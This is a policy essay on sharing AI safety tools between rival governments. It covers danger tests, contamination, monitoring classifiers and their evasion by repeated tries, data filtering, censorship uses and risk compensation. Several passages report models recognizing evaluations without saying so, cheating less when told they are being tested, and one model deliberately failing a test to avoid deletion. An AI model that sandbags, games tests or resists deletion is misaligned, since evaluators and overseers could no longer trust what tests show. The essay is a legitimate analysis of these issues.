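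A laboratory in Shanghai can use Inspect without asking anyone, so the British may never know whether it does. Chinese and Western testers do have some contact. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Shanghai AI Lab and from CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, alongside people from the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list is evidence that the two sides talk, but it doesn't show which tools the Chinese laboratories use.

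Test questions are much riskier to share. They reveal which steps in making a weapon are hard, and they give a developer a target. A cautious laboratory uses a test of hacking ability to find out when to stop, but a laboratory that wants a model to be better at hacking can train twenty versions, test each one and keep the highest scorer. Guest and Williams add that a government may prefer its rivals to be bad at measuring their own offensive abilities, because it is hard to plan around a weapon of unknown power.

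The result of a danger test depends on the tester's technique. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who lets it try once will usually conclude that it can't do the task, while one who lets it try ten times and keeps the best attempt has about a 65 percent chance of seeing it succeed. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind. A recipient that had the questions but not the technique could easily get a falsely reassuring result. But the technique is also the part of a test most likely to improve a model in ordinary use.

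Guest and Williams suggest separating tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, from tests for what they call evasive abilities. Evasive abilities would help a model escape human control, for instance by copying itself onto a server that its developer doesn't run. They would share technical details of the tests for evasive abilities and withhold those of the tests for offensive ones. A rival could use a better weapons model against whoever shared the tests, but it would seem to have little use for a model that escapes its own engineers. Guest and Williams concede that testing whether a model can act independently may also help people build better agents.

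Others would start with the subjects that Guest and Williams avoid. Sheehan lists tests for the ability to discover new pathogens among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange, though he admits that testing for an ability can be close to building it. Asia Society thinks that biological, chemical and nuclear dangers may be the easiest early subject for technical talks, since neither government wants anyone else to gain the ability to cause them.

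The two positions are closer than they look, because governments can discuss a subject without sharing their test questions. American and Chinese officials could agree on a biological threshold and on what should happen when a model crosses it, while each side wrote its own questions. Something similar already happens inside the United States. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons complex, has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they could help someone get a nuclear or radiological weapon. It also worked with the company on a filter for dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are getting the method through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They can use the method while the knowledge needed for the tests stays in the classified setting.

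### When the model has seen the test

If test questions get into a model's training data, which testers call contamination, its score no longer measures the same thing. Suppose a model can answer 40 percent of the questions on a 200-question test, or 80. If it has memorized the answers to 50 questions and gets 40 percent of the other 150 right, its score rises to 110, or 55 percent. A tripwire set at 50 percent would then go off even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

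Although an inflated score is a problem on most tests, it is the safer error on a test of dangerous knowledge, because it leads the developer to take precautions it didn't need. The worse error is a score that is too low, which can happen when someone trains the model to refuse the published questions. The model then scores zero on those 200 questions but may still answer other dangerous ones. A developer could cause this without intending to cheat, by adding every dangerous question it could find to its safety training.

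A further weakness of behavioral tests is that a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The model may not have concluded that it was, and the suspicion would do no harm if the model acted as it would have anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls acting the same despite such suspicion evaluation invariance, and complains that Anthropic measures how often its models suspect a test but hardly estimates how much the suspicion changes their behavior.

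A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a good deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat on a task. The model cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 percent to 53. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But if one sentence can have that effect, a scenario the model has seen in its training data might too.

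Testers also can't rely on a model to disclose that it knows it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. It also describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. A tripwire that depends on measuring ability would miss what such a model can do.

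This complicates the advice from Guest and Williams, because the tests they consider safest to show a rival government, those for evading control, are also the most important to keep away from the models. A giver that accepts their reasoning should share these tests privately with the rival's engineers and ask them to keep the material out of training data. Posting the tests on a public website, the closest equivalent to a magazine article about PALs, would be a mistake. Private sharing is also risky, because a rival that wanted to spoil the giver's tests could post them online itself.

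Writing new questions restores a test after the old ones have been shared, but it takes much longer than changing the code on a lock. Experts need a long time to write a new set of hard biology questions, and they have to check that it is as difficult as the old set. A giver that shares its questions will have to repeat this work to replace them.

### Testing together without showing the test

A government can share test results while keeping the test questions secret. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes findings from more than 30 models, including their abilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology. Companies do something similar. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with some passages removed. But results can be sensitive too. Asia Society notes that in June 2026 American officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the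 government's main source of expertise in testing AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations while the new executive order took effect.

Institutes from friendly governments have also tested models together. The American and British institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used Inspect and Moonshot in a pilot exercise. Joint testing can require each side to give the other privileged access to its models or testing systems, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could compromise either. China also has no obvious partner to offer, since Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered body for evaluating advanced models, according to Asia Society. America's CAISI has the expertise but no power over what companies release.

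Testing a rival's model is difficult because one side wants to protect the model and the other wants to protect the test questions. If the Chinese laboratory sends its model to the Americans, they can study or copy it, but if the Americans send their questions instead, the laboratory can train on them. Letting the Americans query the model over the internet protects the weights, but the laboratory's computers still receive every question.

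Engineers are working on ways around this. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early prototypes suggest that a secure environment can keep test data private. One possible design uses a processor that seals off part of its memory even from the owner of the machine:

1. Both sides read the testing program and agree on it. Open software such as Inspect would suit this, since neither side has to take the other's word for what it does.
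2. One side encrypts its model and the other encrypts its questions. Each releases its key only after the processor has proved that it is running the agreed program.
3. The processor decrypts both inside the sealed memory, runs the test, releases the result and erases the rest.

A large model runs on many chips at once, so the sealed area would have to hold all of them. The proof in the second step also depends on the chip manufacturer, and a Chinese laboratory may not want to rely on an American one.

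The test result leaks a little information. A pass or fail is a single yes-or-no answer, but a score out of 200 carries as much information as nearly eight of them. Repeated testing is the larger problem, as it was with negative guidance to the French. A laboratory that could submit a model as often as it liked might remove one batch of training data at a time and watch the score. After enough attempts, it would know which data made the model better at the forbidden task without having seen a single question. The two sides would have to limit the number of attempts and report only whether the model passed. They would also need a way to show that the model in the sealed memory is the one the laboratory really uses, which is part of the wider problem of proving that a rival runs a safeguard at all.

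## What a rival learns from a copy of a monitoring model

A leaked monitoring model is harder to replace than leaked test questions. Its owner can write new questions, but replacing the model means training another one, and the owner can't be sure that the new model will have different weaknesses.

### How engineers build one

Most monitoring models are language models that engineers have retrained for one job, which is to read text and score how harmful it is. People in the field also call them classifiers, guard models or detectors. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built detectors to keep its model Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

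1. Staff write rules in ordinary language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule. This has to be a model without safety training, since an ordinary one would refuse to write the harmful examples. Software then translates and rewords the examples and disguises some of them as jailbreaks.
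3. Engineers train the detector on these labeled examples. They add a stock of harmless conversations so that it doesn't object to everything.
4. They set a blocking threshold. The detector revises its score with every token (a word or part of a word) that Claude produces, and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes the threshold.

A lower threshold catches more harmful answers and also blocks more harmless ones, so the right setting depends on who uses the service. A Chinese company that received the detector would have to choose its own threshold.

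Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key should need to stay secret, is little help here because training a detector doesn't produce a key. A PAL's secret is a few digits that its owner can change in a minute. The rules behind a detector are easy to guess. Its strength lies in as many as several billion parameters, each of which training has adjusted slightly, and nobody can identify the ones that hold the secret.

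Training a replacement doesn't fully solve the problem either, because two detectors trained on the same examples tend to make similar mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores three detectors gave to attempted attacks. The scores from the two retrained language models agreed more closely with each other than one model's scores did with those from the third detector, which was of a different type.

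### What unlimited tries are worth

If a detector misses 1 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches 100 attempts in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Someone with 100 tries therefore has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one request past it.

A company that runs the detector on its own computers can limit the number of tries. If it closes an account after three blocked requests, the user's chance of success is about 3 percent. Someone with a private copy can test as many requests as they like without anyone noticing, and then send the giver's service only a request that has already worked on the copy.

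The 63 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the tries are independent. A hundred rewordings of one request would tend to fail or succeed together, which brings the chance of at least one success closer to 1 percent, while someone who learned from each failure could do better than 63 percent. The figure shows why the number of tries matters, but it doesn't predict how long a real detector would last.

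The giver has to trust the recipient's security as well as its intentions. A Chinese laboratory might have no interest in attacking an American service, but a criminal who stole the copy from that laboratory would have the same unlimited tries at getting past the monitor.

### What a copy of Anthropic's detectors would contain

Sharma and colleagues tested the first version of Anthropic's detectors by inviting 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, that prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. With a more practical version, Claude refused over 95 percent of a set of test jailbreaks, compared with 14 percent without the detectors. This version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38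 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing.

A programming mistake in the first version let up to 128 more tokens through after the detector had flagged an answer, so one tester briefly seemed to have beaten that version completely. A rival that received a perfect detector could make the same mistake when connecting it to its own models.

The 2026 successor works in two stages. While Claude writes an answer, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes almost no extra computing. If the total looks suspicious, the system sends the conversation to a larger detector that reads both the request and the answer. About 5.5 percent of traffic reaches this second stage.

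Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system requires roughly 1 percent extra computing. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of requests, compared with an earlier figure of 0.38 percent. The new design accounts for only part of this improvement, since Cunningham and colleagues report that a later build of the old design flagged 0.073 percent.

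The evidence that the successor is harder to beat is weaker than it looks. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the successor, about a quarter of the rate for the older design, which had 13 in 695,000. But if the two systems were equally strong, testers would still have found one weakness or none in the successor about 12 percent of the time.

A rival would get little use from a copy of this system as a monitor. The probe's weights fit the activations of one particular Claude model, so they would be meaningless on a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The larger detector can read text from any model, but running it on all traffic, without a probe to select the suspicious part, would increase its workload about eighteenfold. But the detector is a retrained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's commercial models, so a copy would also give the rival most of what is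 in that model.

The design is much easier to transfer than the product. A Chinese laboratory that knows about the two stages can train a probe on its own model, and researchers already publish similar work. For example, *PGuard* (2026) uses Alibaba's Qwen models to test a guard that takes its signals from inside the model it protects.

### Four things a company could give

A company that wants to help a rival monitor its own models has options short of handing over its best detector. It could explain the idea behind it, publish the training recipe, or supply an engine that applies whatever rules the user writes.

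| Gift | What the recipient still has to supply | What it learns about the giver's own detector |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of using one model to watch another | Everything else | Almost nothing |
| The training recipe | A model, rules, examples, testers | The general design |
| An engine that applies the user's rules | Rules, test cases, a good deal of computing | How the engine reasons, but not the giver's rules |
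| The finished detector | A threshold, the connection to its own models, updates | What it flags and, after enough tries, what it misses |

The method for training a monitoring model is fairly safe to share as long as the training data is left out. To train a detector for chemical weapons content, Anthropic needed examples of answers that would help someone make the weapons, so sharing the examples would give a rival those answers. Sharma and colleagues published their method but withheld some details "to preserve system security." They evidently thought that publishing the outline would do little harm but that publishing the other details might be harmful.

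OpenAI released the monitoring model gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary detector infers its rules from thousands of labeled examples, so it has to be retrained when the rules change. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and gives a verdict with its reasons. The user can change the policy at any time without retraining it.

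Of the four gifts, this is the most like a lock whose recipient sets the code, because OpenAI can keep its own policies private and a Chinese company can write rules that OpenAI never sees. But while learning the code of one PAL doesn't help anyone open another, a weakness in the model's reasoning affects everyone who uses it. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, works the same way, so someone who studied the public version closely might learn something about the private one.

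OpenAI found that a detector trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the engine, and that running the engine on everything is slow and takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16 percent of its total computing for this kind of reasoning. A company short of chips might prefer a method for building something that needs less computing.

### When the rules are sensitive too

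In August 2025 Anthropic announced a nuclear filter it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The agency's staff had written a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.

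Anthropic turned the list into a detector. To test it, the company generated more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency checked the results against the correct labels. This kept both the agency's classified knowledge and the users' conversations private.

Anthropic reports that the detector caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. Those figures imply that roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations could make no errors on 80 of them. In use, the detector did flag some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East, and a second system that summarizes flagged conversations together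 had to clear them. It also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know that it was running.

Giving a rival this detector would reveal much of the list. The rival could feed it thousands of sentences, see which ones raised the score, and work out what American experts look for. China has built hydrogen bombs and would probably learn little about weapons this way. A country trying to build its first bomb might learn more, since it could use the detector to find the worrying details in a library's texts as well as in conversations.

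The method, however, could reach China without the list. A Chinese laboratory can't expect to work with the NNSA as Anthropic did, but the Chinese government employs nuclear weapons scientists who could write their own list. Each country would then have a nuclear detector without telling the other anything about nuclear weapons.

### What companies have already released

A rival doesn't need to be given a guard model, because several companies let anyone download theirs. Meta has released versions of Llama Guard since 2023. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in 2025, in three sizes and for 119 languages and dialects.

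Alibaba also published its training method. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples. The team labeled the examples by combining votes from several Qwen models and checked the results against a smaller set labeled by people. It also paired similarly worded requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the detector wouldn't treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

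The team compared the guards by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful text a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On seven English tests of users' requests, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 90.0, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. This comparison somewhat favors Alibaba, because the average uses whichever of Qwen3Guard's two settings, strict or loose, did better on each test. With either setting used throughout, the average is about 86. That is still higher than the scores of Meta's models, so at least on these tests, China would gain nothing if the US gave it Llama Guard.

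Safeguard developers also get help from rivals' models. *PGuard* compares its method with eight separate guard models, at least half of which are built on Qwen models.

These releases show that China already has the idea, the recipe, an engine and good general-purpose detectors, but not that it has a detector as hard to beat as Anthropic's. Open guards sort text into broad categories. Qwen3Guard, for instance, puts instructions for making weapons in the same category as depictions of violence. High scores on public tests also can't replace thousands of hours of attack by people with money at stake.

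The companies have not released their detectors for the most serious dangers. OpenAI uses small, fast models to find conversations about biology, and Safety Reasoner then checks the answers against a detailed list of categories. The public version of Safety Reasoner does not include that list. Anthropic has described its detectors in two papers but has not released the detectors.

This caution may come from fear of attackers, but a detector made from a commercial model is also worth money, so a company would have reason to keep it private even if releasing it were safe. The pattern therefore shows what companies are unwilling to publish, but it is weaker evidence that publishing would be dangerous.

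Guard models may not protect anyone even if a rival has access to them. A guard runs beside a model on the company's computers, so a person who downloads an open-weight model can leave the guard out. Even an excellent American detector could protect only the services that Chinese companies run themselves. It would not stop a criminal who runs a Chinese model at home.

### The same tool can censor

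A Soviet official could use a PAL only to keep a bomb from arming. A content detector, however, looks for whatever its rules or training examples describe, which doesn't have to concern safety. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use its model to find posts about cheating, and a government could just as easily use it to find posts about a demonstration.

China's official definition of AI safety already covers both uses. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a national standard with 31 categories of risk, ranging from terrorism to content that violates "core socialist values." A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and fewer than 5 percent of those it should answer. A companion set of test prompts classifies a question about how to plan a peaceful demonstration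 as a violation of socialist values. A Chinese company that installed an American detector would have to run it alongside filters that meet this standard, and might well retrain it to do both jobs.

Chinese chatbots already use filters of this kind. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues sent 80 politically sensitive questions, each in three written forms, to five services, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. They found separate filters on users' questions, the models' answers and search results (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). Anthropic's first detectors were placed at two of these three points.

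More recently, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China that testers sent to its Kimi K3 model. The benchmark measures whether models help with political influence campaigns, so each blocked prompt made Kimi look safer. An outsider checking whether a donated detector works would face the same problem, because a high refusal rate could reflect either safety or censorship.

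Detectors can be used for surveillance too, since a system that flags a message can also record who sent it. The Chinese standard tells companies to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful prompts. Baidu, which sells content filters to other companies, says it has worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases. Those cases concerned fraud and cybercrime, but passing flagged messages to the police would work equally well against dissent. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues for similar reasons that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out protection from governments.

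But Chinese censors already have their own tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all sell AI censorship systems to smaller companies. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked collection of 133,000 items, with instructions for a language model to sort sensitive content into 38 categories. OpenAI's engine does essentially the same thing, and OpenAI released it months after the leak came to light.

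The reply is mostly right, but Chinese censorship tools are far from perfect. Ablove and colleagues found that filters on answers worked inconsistently, and sometimes let nearly complete answers reach the user's computer before hiding them. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a deeper weakness, which is that the state has few examples of open dissent to train a detector on, because people who fear punishment censor themselves or use coded language. Companies therefore still need human reviewers, and Ryan and colleagues found companies advertising for staff with "political acumen."

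A detector trained only on talk about nuclear weapons would help a censor very little, because retraining it to find dissent would take the same scarce examples as retraining a free Qwen model. The engine would help more. OpenAI recommends it for users who have too few examples to train a detector, which is the difficulty Law describes, though it might still miss the puns and coded phrases that Chinese users invent. Anyone can already download the engine, so withholding it from China is no longer possible.

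A shared monitoring model could do the most harm through the languages it handles. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models are too weak in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan for effective monitoring, and that the Chinese state is paying for models that can monitor them. An American detector that worked well in those languages would give Chinese censors a capability they still lack, even if its makers had trained it only to detect questions about nerve gas.

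## Does a shared safeguard make the rival stronger or bolder?

A monitoring model that reads Uyghur would help a rival more directly than most AI safeguards would. Some safeguards make the AI better at its ordinary work (capability spillover), and others don't change the AI but make its owner more willing to use it (risk compensation). The nuclear locks raised only the second concern, but several AI safety methods raise both.

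### When better behavior is also better performance

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was good at continuing a piece of text but often ignored what its users wanted. It also made things up and was sometimes abusive. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI tried to correct this:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and engineers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
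2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. Engineers used the rankings to train a second model, which predicts how much a person will like an answer.
3. Engineers then adjusted the first model so that its answers scored highly with the second.

The resulting model, InstructGPT, behaved better. When working from text the user supplied, it made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, though it was no less biased. It was also much more useful. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and they preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

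That last result would matter most to a rival short of chips, since a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters needs far less computing power to run. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation until the engineers mixed some of the original training back in. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax." Whether human feedback made the model more capable depends on whether capability is measured by test scores or by usefulness to customers. A rival's companies and armed forces would presumably care more about usefulness.

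The method also works whatever the contractors prefer. RAND points out that the method could be used to train a model to favor freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

Interpretability research spills over more slowly. Researchers try to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its answers, mainly to show whether the model is safe enough for its job. But an engineer who learns what one part of a model does can look for a more efficient part that does the same thing. According to RAND, interpretability findings have in a few cases inspired new building blocks for AI systems. The resulting systems are more efficient but no safer. Because these benefits appear later, often in another laboratory, a government deciding whether to share a finding can't measure them in advance.

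### Measuring the link

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether the chat models that score well on safety tests are also the most capable. For each of 26 models, they combined the results of 12 tests of general ability, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 percent. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, and −1 means that it is reversed.

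| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |

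The tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first three safety tests correlated with ability about as strongly as the ability tests did with each other. A company could improve its scores on those safety tests just by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. In the last two rows, the more capable models behaved worse.

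These figures are limited evidence about spillover because they are only correlations. More capable models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA, but a giver needs to know whether a technique for making models truthful also makes them more capable. Similarly, the negative figure for sycophancy doesn't mean that making a model less sycophantic would make it less capable.

Measuring spillover requires testing the same model with and without the safeguard, for both safety and ability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asked safety researchers to report both, because a method that improves a safety score may also advance dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the tests should be as close as possible to real use. In its example, an agent has to explain its reasoning in a form people can read, which may slow it down, and only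 realistic tasks would show how much that matters.

Filters that sit outside a model do well by this standard. Anthropic's detectors don't change Claude's abilities, and on their own they make the service slightly less useful.

### A safeguard that removes an ability

Some safeguards make a model less capable in the area where its abilities are dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology that could help with weapons from a model's training data, so that the model never learned it. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and more than 90 percent of documents passed without further checking. A small language model then judged whether the flagged documents were really about dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

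They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and some on the full dataset. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but about as well as the unfiltered models on tests of other subjects.

The protection was also hard to undo. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, while the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the forbidden biology. This safeguard stays with a model when someone downloads it, unlike a monitoring model, so it would suit Chinese companies that release their models openly.

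Filtering is a limited safeguard because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. An agent with a search tool could therefore look up what it had never learned. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost anything. The models were small, and the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

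A rival could also use a donated filter, like the nuclear detector, to collect dangerous documents instead of discarding them. Good data for retraining is expensive. The forbidden biology data that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 making its tests and data. They published their filtering code but withheld their data set of filtered text as a precaution. Still, a list of suspicious words would help a government with its own biologists much less than it would help an amateur.

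### What 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is worth

Most techniques will probably fall somewhere between InstructGPT and *Deep Ignorance*. Sheehan imagines one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. But the two percentages measure different things, so the larger safety figure doesn't show that sharing is worthwhile until someone puts a value on each gain.

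Suppose that accidents and crimes involving Chinese AI cost Americans $20 billion a year, and that "25 percent safer" means a quarter fewer of them. Sharing the technique then saves Americans $5 billion a year. If each extra percentage point of Chinese capability costs the United States $1 billion a year in lost business and weaker defenses, the technique's two-point boost costs $2 billion, so sharing it is worthwhile. But if the accidents and crimes cost Americans only $4 billion a year, sharing the technique saves them $1 billion and still costs $2 billion, even though the ratio of safety gain to capability gain is the same. With these percentages, sharing is worthwhile only if the yearly harm is more than eight times the yearly cost of one extra point of capability.

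A calculation of the giver's own interest should count only harm that reaches the giver. A Chinese chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Chengdu hurts people there, but a Chinese model that helps someone make a virus threatens everyone. So the same 25 percent could be worth very little or a great deal to Americans, depending on which accidents it prevents.

Capability is equally hard to measure because it has no natural unit. Ren and colleagues scored their models from −7.56 to 4.85, with zero as the average, so "2 percent more capable" has no meaning on their scale. Time may be a better measure. If a safeguard improves a rival's models by as much as they would improve in two weeks anyway, it saves the rival about two weeks, which the giver can compare with the length of its lead. The particular ability also matters, since even a small improvement in finding software flaws may be harmful,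 unlike one in writing poems.

A safeguard can also strengthen a rival without teaching it anything, because it saves work. A laboratory that receives a finished monitoring system can move the engineers who would have built it to its next model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) mathematically models a similar effect, in which computing power becomes cheaper for competing developers. It finds that safety can go up or down, depending on whether the extra computing does more for safety or for performance. The paper leaves the sharing of knowledge to later work, but the same logic should apply to any gift that frees resources. The saving matters little if the rival wasn't going to build a monitoring system.

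### Safer cars and assembled bombs

Even a safeguard with no spillover can change how people behave. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment that American law had begun to require in cars. He argued that drivers weigh the time they save by driving fast against the chance of getting hurt. A safer car makes speeding less dangerous for the driver, so people drive faster. Peltzman concluded that faster driving had canceled almost all of the equipment's benefit and had shifted some of the danger from people in cars to pedestrians.

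Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which applies the idea to AI, describes the offset as partial and cites research that found more aggressive play in youth ice hockey after helmets became compulsory. Gerald Wilde's 1982 theory of risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behavior to return to a target level of risk, is closer to Peltzman's view.

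The part of Peltzman's argument that applies best to a gift between rivals is about pedestrians. A driver who speeds accepts some of the danger in return for getting there sooner, but a pedestrian faces the danger without any benefit. A country that gives a safeguard to a rival is partly in the pedestrian's position, because the rival benefits from using its AI more boldly while some of the accidents cross the border.

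Peter Feaver, the political scientist who helped document the American offers of PALs, has made the corresponding objection about nuclear weapons. A new nuclear state that doesn't trust its controls may store the nuclear cores of its bombs away from the rest, so that a thief or a rogue officer would have to get both parts and put them together. Locks might encourage the state to keep complete weapons with its troops instead, which was also the American worry about Pakistan.

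In that case, a good lock could make things worse. Suppose an assembled bomb without a lock is 20 times as likely to go off without authorization as one kept in pieces, and a lock prevents 90 percent of those detonations. The locked bomb is still twice as likely to go off without authorization as the one in pieces. The lock therefore reduces the risk if the state was going to assemble its bombs anyway, but increases it if the state assembles them because it has the lock.

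### How much extra use cancels the gain

The arithmetic of Soviet locks and alert days also applies to AI, where use can grow very quickly. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 unsupervised jobs a month and cause one serious accident in every 5,000 jobs, or two a month. A donated monitoring model halves the rate to one in 10,000. Reassured, the company lets the agents do 30,000 jobs a month, and accidents rise from two a month to three.

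The expected number of accidents is the number of uses multiplied by the chance of an accident per use. If a safeguard cuts that chance by a fraction *r*, the expected number falls as long as use grows by less than a factor of 1/(1 − *r*).

| Cut in accidents per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.33 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

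Use can therefore grow much more under a strong safeguard than under a weak one before it cancels the safeguard's benefit. Attackers like those in Anthropic's tests would have to try more than 17 times as often to get as many forbidden answers past the company's first practical detectors as they got without them.

The calculation should count only the extra use that the safeguard causes. If the company would have tripled its use anyway because agents had become cheaper, it would have had six accidents a month without the monitoring model and has three with it. An outsider would see accidents rise from two to three whether or not the safeguard caused the extra use, and couldn't tell from that alone whether sharing it had done harm or good.

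Accidents can also become more serious. An army might use a newly monitored system as often as before but move it from planning deliveries to choosing targets, which is the kind of change that worries RAND. If a targeting error does ten times as much damage, the expected harm is five times as high even if monitoring halves the error rate.

### What mathematical models of races predict

These examples rest on assumptions about how the rival would respond. Several researchers have instead worked out the response using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do.

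Feaver and Niou (1996) argue in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* that rules denying materials to would-be nuclear states make it more likely that a state which defies them will end up with an unsafe arsenal. The United States can then keep condemning the arsenal, attack it or help to make it safer. A state deciding whether to build weapons will consider which response is likely, and expecting help could encourage it. This is a serious objection to promising locks to every new nuclear state, but it hardly applies to AI in China, because China needs no encouragement to develop it.

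*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

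If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the highest possible capability. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 0.5, each chooses *s* = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If both teams then receive a safeguard that halves how much precautions slow them down, the effect is mathematically the same as doubling *μ*. Each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. In this race, teams choose more safety when precautions slow them down less, so there is no risk compensation.

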